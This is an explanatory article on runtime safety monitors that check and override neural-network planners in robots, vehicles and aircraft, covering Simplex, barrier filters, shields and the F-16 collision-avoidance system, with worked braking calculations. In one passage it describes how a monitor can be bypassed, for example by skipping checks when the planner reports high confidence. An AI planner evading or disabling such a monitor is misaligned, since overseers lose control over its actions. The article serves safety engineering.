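# Separating a safety monitor from an AI planner in robots and autonomous vehicles

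## What the separation is and what the argument claims

Runtime assurance is a branch of safety engineering that relies on checks during operation as well as on proof and testing beforehand. In robots and autonomous vehicles, it usually means separating two components. A planner, now often a neural network, proposes what the machine does next. A much simpler monitor sits between the planner and the motors and can block or replace the proposal. Engineers who build machines this way hope to prove the monitor correct without having to prove the planner correct.

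A delivery robot might carry parcels along city pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second, with a neural network as its planner. The network takes in camera images and distance readings and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Before the operator runs the robot among pedestrians, someone has to give a reason to believe it will not hurt them.

### Why inspection and test driving fall short

An engineer can learn little from reading the network, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a decision to stop for a child. Researchers can prove properties of some networks, but in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) judge that learned controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on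 drones, Slagel, White and colleagues are just as doubtful about the traditional methods, because human inspectors make mistakes and nobody has time to test every case.

The remaining option is to drive the robot and count accidents, but the test would have to be very long. Suppose the operator wants at most one serious injury per ten million kilometres. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−rd). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the operator needs an injury-free test long enough that a robot with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without an injury. This requires e^(−rd) ≤ 0.05, so d ≥ ln 20 / r, or about 3/r. For the operator's target, that is about 30 million kilometres.

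For the delivery robot, that distance is 30 million kilometres without an injury. A fleet of 200 robots driving at full speed for ten hours a day would need more than seven years to cover it. If one injury occurs, the distance rises to about 47 million kilometres and the time to twelve years. The result also applies only to the network tested, in the streets and weather it drove in. If the developers retrain the network, they must either drive the distance again or argue that the new version is no worse.

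The requirement in aviation is even stricter. Hobbs and colleagues cite the American standard for commercial aircraft, under which a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, a single aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate.

### From sensors to motors

In a robot with a monitor, software uses raw sensor readings to estimate the state, meaning where the robot is, how fast it is going, and where the people are. The planner uses that estimate to propose a command. The monitor checks the state and the proposed command against a safety rule, which is a precise condition on the state. If the command passes, it goes to the motors unchanged. If it fails, a trusted fallback behaviour, such as braking to a standstill, replaces it. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor maps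 a state x and a desired input u_des to an actual input u_act. It should keep u_act as close to u_des as possible without breaking the safety rule.

The rule should be worded so that the robot can keep it. The robot can obey "Never be in motion while a person is within half a metre" by stopping in time, but it cannot guarantee "Stay half a metre away from people", because a pedestrian can walk up to it.

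Engineers have reinvented this arrangement many times. Hobbs and colleagues list nine names for it, including emergency braking and sandboxing. The names that matter most for robots and cars describe versions of one idea more than rival inventions. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches from the planner to a simpler controller. A safety filter typically changes the planner's command by the smallest amount that keeps the rule. "Shield" is the usual term in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and the monitor may also operate during training. The planner can even be a person. In Hobbs and colleagues' running example, a system on the F-16 fighter takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

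The fourth name, doer/checker, comes with a more detailed design. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, defines doing as performing autonomous control and checking as confirming that the control signals are safe to execute. The design allows the doer to fail in any way, "even maliciously". The checkers, which the patent calls safety gates, are built to a higher standard, possibly without autonomy techniques, so that only a small part of the software needs the costly methods of safety engineering.

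Koopman and colleagues also explain why the more obvious remedies fail. Two computers running the same software will fail together on the same defect. Developing two different programs at least doubles the cost, and for autonomy software, perhaps nobody knows how to write even one to the required standard.

In earlier versions of doer/checker, the checker shuts the whole function down when the doer misbehaves. That is tolerable for a robot on a pavement but doesn't work for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. The patent therefore adds a second doer, with its own gate, whose only job is to plan a way to safety. A selector forwards the main doer's output if its gate has approved it. If not, the selector forwards the approved safety plan, or a default command if there isn't one. The second gate also stores the last safety plan it approved, so if the second doer later produces something unusable,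 the vehicle can use the stored plan after the gate checks it again.

### The argument in numbered steps

Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the safety rule for ever. The argument then runs:

1. The machine starts in a recoverable state.
2. No command reaches the motors except through the monitor.
3. The monitor passes a planner's command only if carrying it out until the next check keeps the rule and leaves the machine in a recoverable state.
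4. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes the motors, and from a recoverable state it keeps the rule.
5. Therefore the machine keeps the safety rule whatever the planner proposes.

The argument uses induction over the checks to show that the machine is in a recoverable state at each one. If a command passes, the machine is still in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and every state the machine then passes through is recoverable because the fallback could continue from there.

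Premise 3 removes the need to inspect the planner because it covers every possible command, regardless of which ones the planner tends to produce. The conclusion would hold whether the network was well trained, badly trained or replaced with a random number generator, although a bad planner would make the robot brake more often.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so that it stops from top speed in one second and 0.75 metres. Suppose also that the monitor checks ten times a second and that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. The robot can advance 0.15 metres between two checks and another 0.75 metres while braking. In those 1.1 seconds, a pedestrian can come 2.2 metres closer. Adding the half metre in the rule gives 3.6 metres, so at top speed the monitor must reject any command to keep going when somebody is nearer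 than that.

The claim that the system stays safe "whatever the planner proposes" also depends on physical limits that the planner cannot exceed. If 1.5 metres per second is only how fast the network has learned to drive, the calculation guarantees nothing; the motors or the electronics that control them must enforce the limit. Slagel and colleagues show this dependence by checking the argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. They treat the untrusted controller as a black box and set out to prove that the system starts out safe, that it stays safe under that controller until the handover and arrives there in a condition the fallback can manage, and that the fallback keeps it safe afterwards. In their example of one drone following another, they still assume upper and lower limits on the black box's speed. Through the proof, they also found that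 the monitor must sample at intervals no longer than the difference between top and minimum speed divided by the braking rate.

Hobbs and colleagues claim that a verified monitor guarantees safety for the entire system and for all time, regardless of the planner. In the same article they write that the method should add to safety confidence and is no substitute for some confidence in the planner. These statements can both be true because the guarantee is about a model of the machine, and real machines depart from their models. The planner's quality still matters as long as the monitor's coverage, meaning the fraction of the planner's accidents it prevents, is below 100%. Suppose the planner on its own would injure someone every 100,000 kilometres and coverage is 99%. The planner and monitor together would then injure someone every ten million kilometres. With a planner ten times worse and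 the same coverage, they would injure someone every million kilometres.

### Assurance cases and certification at run time

Engineers set out arguments of this kind in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. The older approach, certification by standards, prescribes a development process and a list of tests but leaves the claims and argument mostly implicit. Rushby thinks this can work very well where technology changes slowly, but less well for systems the standard's writers did not foresee. Assurance cases began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

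For the delivery robot, the claim would be that it never moves while a person is within half a metre, on the pavements of a named city and with loads up to a named weight. The evidence would be brake tests, sensor trials and a proof of the monitor's code, and the numbered premises would supply the argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks for more detail in the top-level claim, including the operating domain, the criteria for acceptable risk and the versions of the models in use. The planner's version matters for the claim that the robot delivers parcels and for every harm outside the rule, although the design is attractive because the claim about the rule itself does not depend on that version.

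Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of an assurance case to be deductive, so that the conclusion follows from the premises without further judgement, and they accept that this can require extra evidence. Rushby's earlier paper writes the case as a theorem, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, meaning that under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Whatever the engineers are unsure of becomes an explicit assumption, and the machine can check some of those assumptions while it runs. For instance, if the case assumes that a robot can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot can measure its deceleration at every stop and report when wet leaves have made the assumption false.

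This is the core of what Rushby calls runtime certification, in which some of the evidence for certifying a system is gathered after it enters service. He describes the term as provocative, and he does not want runtime certification to replace the work done beforehand. A false assumption does not always mean that an accident is near, so the response can range from a log entry to a repair. The idea is now one of several, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists it alongside dynamic assurance cases and adaptive safety cases.

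Some assumptions are hard to check. Rushby's example is a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. Its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart algorithm assumed there was at most one. The autopilot began to respond to essentially random inputs. Checking the assumption directly would have required a way to tell which accelerometers were faulty, which is not always feasible.

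### Seven conditions

Seven conditions have to hold for the argument to make a real machine safer. Conditions 2 to 6 below are needed for the premises to be true. The other two determine whether the conclusion protects people, because a machine can satisfy the whole argument and still hurt someone if the rule is the wrong one or if staff have disconnected the monitor.

1. The rule captures the harm. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, note that a mobile robot can kill someone without the failure of any component, simply because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. A monitor whose rule mentions only stationary obstacles would find nothing wrong.

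2. The monitor knows enough about the state. It can detect a violation only if the relevant facts reach it through some interface, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts it. A crouching child and a bin bag may give the same sensor readings. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that when two situations look identical to the monitor and call for different decisions, no method of checking can be both highly reliable and highly permissive.

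3. The monitor acts while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, so a rule against hitting walls is still intact, and no brake can save it.

4. The fallback works from there. A standstill is a good refuge on a pavement and a poor one on a level crossing. Braking also depends on grip, which the monitor may not know.

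5. The planner can neither bypass the monitor nor share its faults. A bypass can be subtle. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, which hands the decision back to the planner. Sharing a fault is easier still: if both components rely on one camera and mud covers the lens, both miss the pedestrian. That is a common-cause failure, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against adding up pieces of evidence without considering it.

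6. The monitor and the fallback are simple enough to verify. "Who checks the checker?", ask Hobbs and colleagues. A second monitor to watch the monitor only moves the question along. The answer from the Simplex camp is plain switching logic and manoeuvres planned in advance. There is a corollary that enthusiasts may overlook: if a simple controller can do the whole job, the designers should use that and leave the monitor out, since it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

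7. Interventions do little harm, and they are rare enough that people leave the monitor switched on. On 12 May 1997 the display software of an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. Rushby relates that the roll was real. The pilots were trying to recover from an upset, and their displays went blank.

The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took the seventh condition so seriously that they ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's opinion that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In 1995, researchers tested how late an intervention could come by having pilots fly at the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results,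 the engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground.

A monitor can thus fail by omission (not acting when it should) or by commission (acting when it should not). Guarding against one kind of failure tends to cause more of the other. The delivery robot's calculation assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. A running child might reach 4, and to allow for that the monitor would have to brake for anyone within 5.8 metres. The robot would then make little progress on a busy pavement, and its operator would soon want to make the monitor less sensitive. Which error to accept depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors can reopen needlessly many times a day with little harm, because people can take the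 stairs.

### What the claim leaves out

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. Gleirscher and Kugele trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport in 1977. Rushby reports from earlier analyses, including his own, that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. A robot that never leaves the depot keeps the safety rule but doesn't deliver its parcel, so delivery depends on the planner.

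The gap can itself be dangerous. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. The computer in charge was sending the right commands to the pumps, but a fault blocked them. Rushby's remedy is to set a deadline that a monitor can check, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour". A similar rule for the robot would be "clear a road crossing within thirty seconds". When that deadline approaches, however, braking doesn't help, and the fallback must be able to drive the robot off the road through whatever traffic is there. The engineers now need a solution to this planning problem that they can verify.

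The claim is also limited to the harms the rule names. Besides collisions, Gleirscher and Kugele list falls down the stairs and dropped valuables as harms for a warehouse robot, and a rule about distance from people covers neither. Each further harm needs its own rule, sensors and fallback. Two rules can also conflict, as when a robot on a tram track should stop for a pedestrian but also move off the track. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, researchers were still studying how best to combine several fallbacks in one machine.

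## The Simplex architecture and the switch to a simpler controller

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software while the machine is running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to their 1998 article *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Their other article of that year, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. The untrusted component was the new software, which might control the process better than the old version but might also have bugs.

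Lui Sha made the general case for Simplex in 2001. A common way to make software reliable is diversity, in which several teams write different versions in the hope that they won't all fail together. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides by Foo named after Sha's article, reports Sha's finding that dividing the development budget among teams can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. It matters more that the system has one simple, reliable component that can look after its critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

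Today the untrusted component is often a neural network, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which warns that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls this rule the key challenge of the design. The rule must switch early enough for the fallback to help, but not so early that the planner is hardly used.

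### One control cycle

In this example, a robot drives straight at a wall. Its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared, and its planner can accelerate it at up to 1 metre per second squared. After a planner's command takes effect, up to 0.2 seconds pass before the monitor can replace it. The safety rule is that the robot must not hit the wall, and the fallback is full braking.

Suppose a cycle starts with the robot 2 metres from the wall.

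1. The sensors report the state, which is a distance of 2 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second.
2. The planner proposes to accelerate as hard as it can.
3. The monitor predicts the state 0.2 seconds later if the motors carry out the proposal. The robot would be 1.58 metres from the wall and moving at 2.2 metres per second.
4. The monitor asks whether the fallback could still cope from there. Full braking from 2.2 metres per second takes 1.21 metres, and 1.58 metres are available.
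5. The monitor passes the command to the motors.

In the next cycle, the planner proposes to accelerate again. That would put the robot 1.12 metres from the wall at 2.4 metres per second, and it would need 1.44 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command, the fallback controller applies the brakes, and the robot stops 0.37 metres short of the wall.

At 1.12 metres the robot would not yet have broken the rule, but it could no longer have kept it.

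### Allowed, invariant and recoverable states

Control theorists express this with sets of states. Write d for the robot's distance from the wall and v for its speed towards it. A state is allowed if it satisfies the safety rule at that moment, which here means d ≥ 0. (The robot may come to rest against the wall.)

A set S is forward invariant if a machine that starts in S never leaves it:

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

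Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is defined only for a machine together with a controller. The wall robot's allowed states are not forward invariant under full braking, because a robot 10 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second will leave them even with its brakes fully on.

The recoverable set is the largest set of allowed states that is forward invariant under the fallback. If the brakes slow the robot at rate b, its braking distance is v²/(2b), so the recoverable set contains every state with d ≥ v²/(2b). While the robot brakes, the distance d shrinks at rate v, and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate because the speed falls at rate b. The difference between them therefore stays constant, so the robot remains in the set and stops with the margin it had when braking began. In the cycle above, that margin was 1.58 − 1.21 = 0.37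 metres.

A better fallback gives a larger recoverable set. If the robot braked at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 2 metres instead of 1 to stop from 2 metres per second, and the planner could no longer use the extra metre. The viability kernel is the largest set that any controller could keep invariant. For the wall robot, it is the same as the recoverable set of full braking, because no controller can stop the robot sooner.

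Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, study a machine with a much weaker fallback, an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The device cannot remove insulin, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. The monitor must therefore block an excessive dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

For one robot and one wall, the recoverable set is a single inequality. For machines with many state variables, engineers often cannot compute the set, or can compute only a small part of it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the fallback from the current state for a few seconds. It checks that the predicted path stays within the allowed states and ends in one known to stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft, a safe circle. The monitor doesn't need the complete recoverable set because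 it tests only the current state.

### A threshold that permits a crash

The obvious switching rule for the wall robot is to brake when the distance to the wall equals the braking distance. At 2 metres per second, the braking distance is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 metre.

This rule permits a crash. Suppose the planner accelerates as the robot crosses the 1-metre line. When the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds later, the robot has covered 0.42 metres and sped up to 2.2 metres per second. It needs 1.21 metres to stop but has only 0.58 left, so it hits the wall at about 1.6 metres per second. Even if the planner holds its speed during the delay, the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

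An engineer who notices the delay might add the 0.4 metres that the robot covers in 0.2 seconds at constant speed and move the line to 1.4 metres. A planner that accelerates during the delay can still crash the robot, now at just under 1 metre per second. The threshold has to allow for the delay, for the worst command the planner could give during it, and for the longer braking distance that results. With δ for the delay and a for the planner's maximum acceleration, it is

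D(v) = vδ + aδ²/2 + (v + aδ)²/(2b).

At 2 metres per second, the first two terms come to 0.42 metres and the last to 1.21, which gives 1.63 metres. The correction matters most, in proportion, when the robot is slow:

| Speed | Braking distance alone | With delay and worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.58 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.63 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 3.18 m |

### Why the proof covers every planner

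If the monitor leaves the planner in control only while d ≥ D(v), the robot never runs into the wall. Whenever a planner's command is driving the motors, the robot must have satisfied d ≥ D(v) at some point in the preceding 0.2 seconds, because otherwise the monitor would already have replaced the command. Since then, the robot has travelled at most vδ + aδ²/2 and its speed has risen to at most v + aδ. The distance left is therefore at least (v + aδ)²/(2b), which is enough to stop from the highest speed the robot can have reached, so the state is still recoverable. The fallback therefore always starts from a recoverable state, and full braking keeps the robot in the recoverable set.

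The planner enters this proof only through a, the limit on its acceleration.

A monitor that uses D(v) checks only the state and assumes the worst possible command. A monitor that also checks the command, as in the cycle above, can allow more commands. At 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second, the D(v) threshold requires braking. But if the planner's command is only to hold the current speed, the robot will be 1.1 metres away after 0.2 seconds with a braking distance of 1.0 metre, so the second monitor can allow it. Phan and colleagues list both methods and add a third for machines whose next state is uncertain. In the third, the monitor computes every state the machine could reach in one step and switches to the simpler controller if any of them is outside the recoverable set.

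*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, uses a theorem prover to analyze a similar braking problem. The vehicle starts at rest and must stop a set distance before a wall. The planner is again a black box, with its acceleration limited to A, and the fallback brakes at the same rate. If L is the distance from the start to the stopping line, the vehicle must have travelled no more than half of L at the handover, and its speed must not exceed √(AL). A vehicle that brakes only as hard as it accelerates needs the same distance to stop as it took to reach its speed, so the halfway point is the latest safe place to hand over.

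### Altering the command: control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor switches control between the AI planner and a simpler controller, with nothing in between. A robot driving toward a wall therefore accelerates freely until it reaches the threshold and then brakes with full force, which wears out the machinery and would be unpleasant for a passenger. If the monitor returns control to the planner as soon as the danger has passed, the robot can also switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter.

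A control barrier function replaces the switch with a gradual correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. For the wall robot, h = 4d − v² will do, because it is zero exactly when the distance equals the braking distance. To keep the robot in the set, it would be enough to forbid h to fall when it is zero. But a rule that acts only on the edge itself is useless in practice, so the filter limits how fast h may fall everywhere in the set:

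ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the wall, h is large and may fall quickly. As the robot nears the edge, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing.

If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then ḣ = −2v(2 + u), and the condition becomes an upper limit on u. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second with γ = 1 per second, the limit is u ≤ d − 3. Four metres from the wall, the planner may use its full acceleration of 1. At 3 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 2 metres it must brake at a rate of at least 1, and at 1 metre it must brake at the full rate of 2. The filter passes on the permitted value nearest to the planner's command. With several motors and several rules, the robot's computer finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

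The filter changes each command as little as possible, but it may start early. With γ = 1, it starts restraining an accelerating robot 4 metres from the wall, whereas the Simplex monitor would not intervene until 1.63 metres. Raising γ to 4 moves the first correction to 1.75 metres and makes the braking more abrupt. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of monitor on a wall problem like this one, the barrier filters were slightly more conservative than the Simplex switches.

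Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The natural first choice, h = d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which the current command cannot affect, so the condition places no limit on the command. The mathematics also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, whereas a computer does so only at intervals. If a robot is standing still 1 centimetre from the wall, ḣ is zero whatever the planner commands, so the filter permits full acceleration. If 0.2 seconds pass before the next correction, the robot rolls up to 2 centimetres and hits the wall. The formula for D(v) gives the missing margin, which is 3 centimetres for a robot at rest.

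The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, relies on a filter of this kind. Visitors submit programs to drive a group of small robots, and the operators cannot inspect every program. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the laboratory treats each program as a black box and uses barrier functions to stop the robots from colliding, while changing the visitor's experiment as little as possible. The setting is favourable because a motion-capture system tracks the robots and the planning model is simple enough that the engineers could compute the safe sets in advance.

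### Shields for planners that are still learning

Reinforcement learning has a similar safeguard called a shield. Phan and colleagues describe one that engineers derive automatically from a description of how the machine behaves and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The method needs a finite number of states, so for the wall robot, engineers would have to divide distance and speed into cells and treat every state in a cell as if it were the worst one there.

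A shield can also protect the machine while the planner learns, but this may produce a poor planner. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps for each. In one arrangement, the shield replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from its own unrecoverable command, which carried a large penalty, and the run ended safely. The researchers then removed the shield and tested the controllers from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained with penalties never issued an unrecoverable command, while those trained on replacements issued one in every run, on average after about 15 of a possible 500 steps.

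This is probably because the algorithm never learned the value of its own bad proposals. The guarantee still holds while the shield stays on, but a planner trained this way may trigger the shield constantly, and a robot that is always being corrected does little useful work. The pendulum is a small problem, though, and the result may not carry over to others.

### Checking a backup plan at run time: Black-Box Simplex

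Classic Simplex needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved correct. This is easy for the wall robot, but nobody may know how to write such a controller for fifteen aircraft converging on one point, even if a neural network usually finds safe paths for them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. Its monitor checks a complete backup plan in every cycle, so neither the planner nor the fallback has to be correct.

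When the wall robot is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the planner proposes to accelerate. The fallback controller builds a plan that starts with that command, accelerating for 0.2 seconds, then braking to a standstill and staying there. The monitor simulates the plan and finds that the robot would stop 0.37 metres from the wall, so it accepts and stores the plan and sends the first command to the motors. In the next cycle, the planner proposes to accelerate again, but even the best plan the fallback controller can build from that command would hit the wall. The monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to brake.

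The robot moves exactly as it did under classic Simplex, but the safety of the braking no longer depends on the code that generated it. If the fallback controller had crashed, entered an endless loop or produced an absurd plan, the monitor would still have had the stored plan. The monitor also uses the stored plan if its own simulation takes too long.

The safety proof is that the robot always has a safe plan, because it starts with one that is safe forever and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem, which they call transparency. If the planner's commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that plan, then the planner's command reaches the motors in every cycle.

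*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, summarises two simulations. In one, twelve robots spaced around a circle all had to cross to the opposite side. In the other, fifteen F-16s crossed a circle, with a fallback built on neural networks that compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice. The compression introduces errors, and in the full paper, aircraft collided when they followed the networks directly. With the monitor in place, they kept 1,500 feet apart. In the robot simulation, all the robots still reached their targets, which is more informative than the absence of crashes. The theorem already rules out collisions in a machine that behaves like the monitor's model, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine reaches its target.

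This approach requires a more complicated monitor that can simulate whole plans quickly, and engineers must trust the simulator as they would have trusted a verified fallback. It is worthwhile when checking a plan is much easier than finding one, but it would be pointless for the wall robot.

### Handing control back: Neural Simplex

After the robot has stopped in front of the wall, somebody has to decide when the planner may drive again. According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex kept a rejected planner disabled until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable when testing a software upgrade in a factory, but a robot that needs a technician after every intervention isn't much use.

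Neural Simplex returns control to the planner automatically, but requires more clearance to do so than to take control away. In simulations, a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second drives towards a target among obstacles. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres. It stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The planner then resumes control. The gap between the two distances prevents chatter but does not affect safety, because the monitor checks every command after the handback as it did before.

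While the fallback drives, the planner keeps running in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode. The software simulates each of the planner's proposals, attaches a large penalty to the unrecoverable ones and retrains the network on the results. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 rounds of retraining. The researchers then tested the planner alone from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Extending the original training by 3 million samples helped less.

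The planner did not improve steadily, and after 20,000 rounds its average score was lower than before retraining. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the figures show mainly that the planner learned to handle the difficult spots on one course. The guarantee does not depend on the retraining going well. If retraining had made the planner worse, the fallback would have driven more often.

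### What the model has to get right

Every design in this section assumes that the numbers in the monitor's model are correct for the real machine. Suppose the floor in front of the wall is wet and the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. The Simplex monitor still hands over at 1.63 metres. In the worst case, the robot is 1.21 metres from the wall and moving at 2.2 metres per second when the brakes take hold, and it hits the wall at 1.1 metres per second. With Black-Box Simplex, the stored plan in the example above had 0.37 metres to spare, so the robot hits the wall more slowly, at about 0.3 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals well with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the machine moves, and the original design may not work for the changed machine.

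Engineers can put a range into the model in place of a single number. If the brakes may deliver anything between 1.5 and 2, a robot at 2.2 metres per second may need anything from 1.21 to 1.61 metres to stop, and the monitor must treat the whole range as possible. The threshold at 2 metres per second rises from 1.63 to 2.03 metres, and the robot has to keep that distance on dry floors too. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applies the same idea to vehicles among other vehicles. The monitor computes the set of states its own vehicle could reach over a short period and switches if this set touches an obstacle or the set that another vehicle could reach. (A wall at least stays where it is. Distance rules for traffic also need assumptions about how the other drivers behave.)

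The designs depend on the model in different ways. Classic Simplex needs limits on the planner's acceleration, the delay and the braking rate. A barrier filter also needs to know how strongly each command affects the machine at each moment, because it calculates a permitted value instead of choosing between two controllers. Black-Box Simplex has to predict the result of a whole plan, and Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions become more sensitive to noise as the plan gets longer. Neural Simplex uses the model both to judge commands and to generate training examples, so an error in the model can cause errors in both the monitor and the planner. Phan and colleagues also assume that the controllers can observe the full state. When sensor readings are uncertain, a planner that keeps retrying creates a separate problem.

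A switching margin that is just large enough in a model may be too small on a real robot. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues simulated a rover that must never run out of power. Its fallback controller retraces the route to the last charging station. The monitor switches to the fallback when the battery holds just enough energy for that journey plus the most the planner could waste before the next check. In their run, the switch came at 29.07 units out of 100, and the rover reached the station with 0.07 units left. They call this a tight switching condition. They assumed that the rover can stop instantly and retrace its path without error, but on a real rover a slipping wheel would quickly use up the remaining 0.07 units.

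### The version in service: the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 works on the same principle, with a human pilot as the planner. In May 2016, less than two years after the system was first installed on the jets, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

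The monitor tests whether the fallback would still work. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the computer starts the recovery, and it ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The engineers chose this manoeuvre over a trajectory optimised for each situation because they could verify it in advance. Pilots also learn it in training, so they recognise what the aircraft is doing, which helped persuade them to accept the system.

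The requirements follow the designers' order of priorities, which puts preventing collisions last. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. It also does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. In all these situations, the designers accepted the risk of the system failing to act when needed to avoid it acting when it should not. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

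The proof for the wall robot requires every command to pass through the monitor, so it does not apply to the F-16, where the pilot acts as the planner and can turn the monitor off. The designers had a practical reason to allow this, since Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more when they could turn it off, but a learned planner should not be able to turn off its monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the 2016 recovery in detail but do not give the total number of pilots saved. Estimating coverage would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. They do report that test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98% reliable. If this means that 98% of the necessary recoveries succeed, the system is a large benefit to a trained pilot, who rarely needs a recovery, but it would be much less reassuring with a learned planner that needed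 one every day.

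## Sizewell B and the probability that a monitor has no faults

Engineers can prove a simple monitor correct and still have overlooked something, so a careful assessor allows some chance that it has a fault. A complex planner will certainly fail sometimes. To judge how safe the two are together, the assessor has to combine the chance that the monitor has a fault with the chance that the planner fails. One method for doing this grew out of a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

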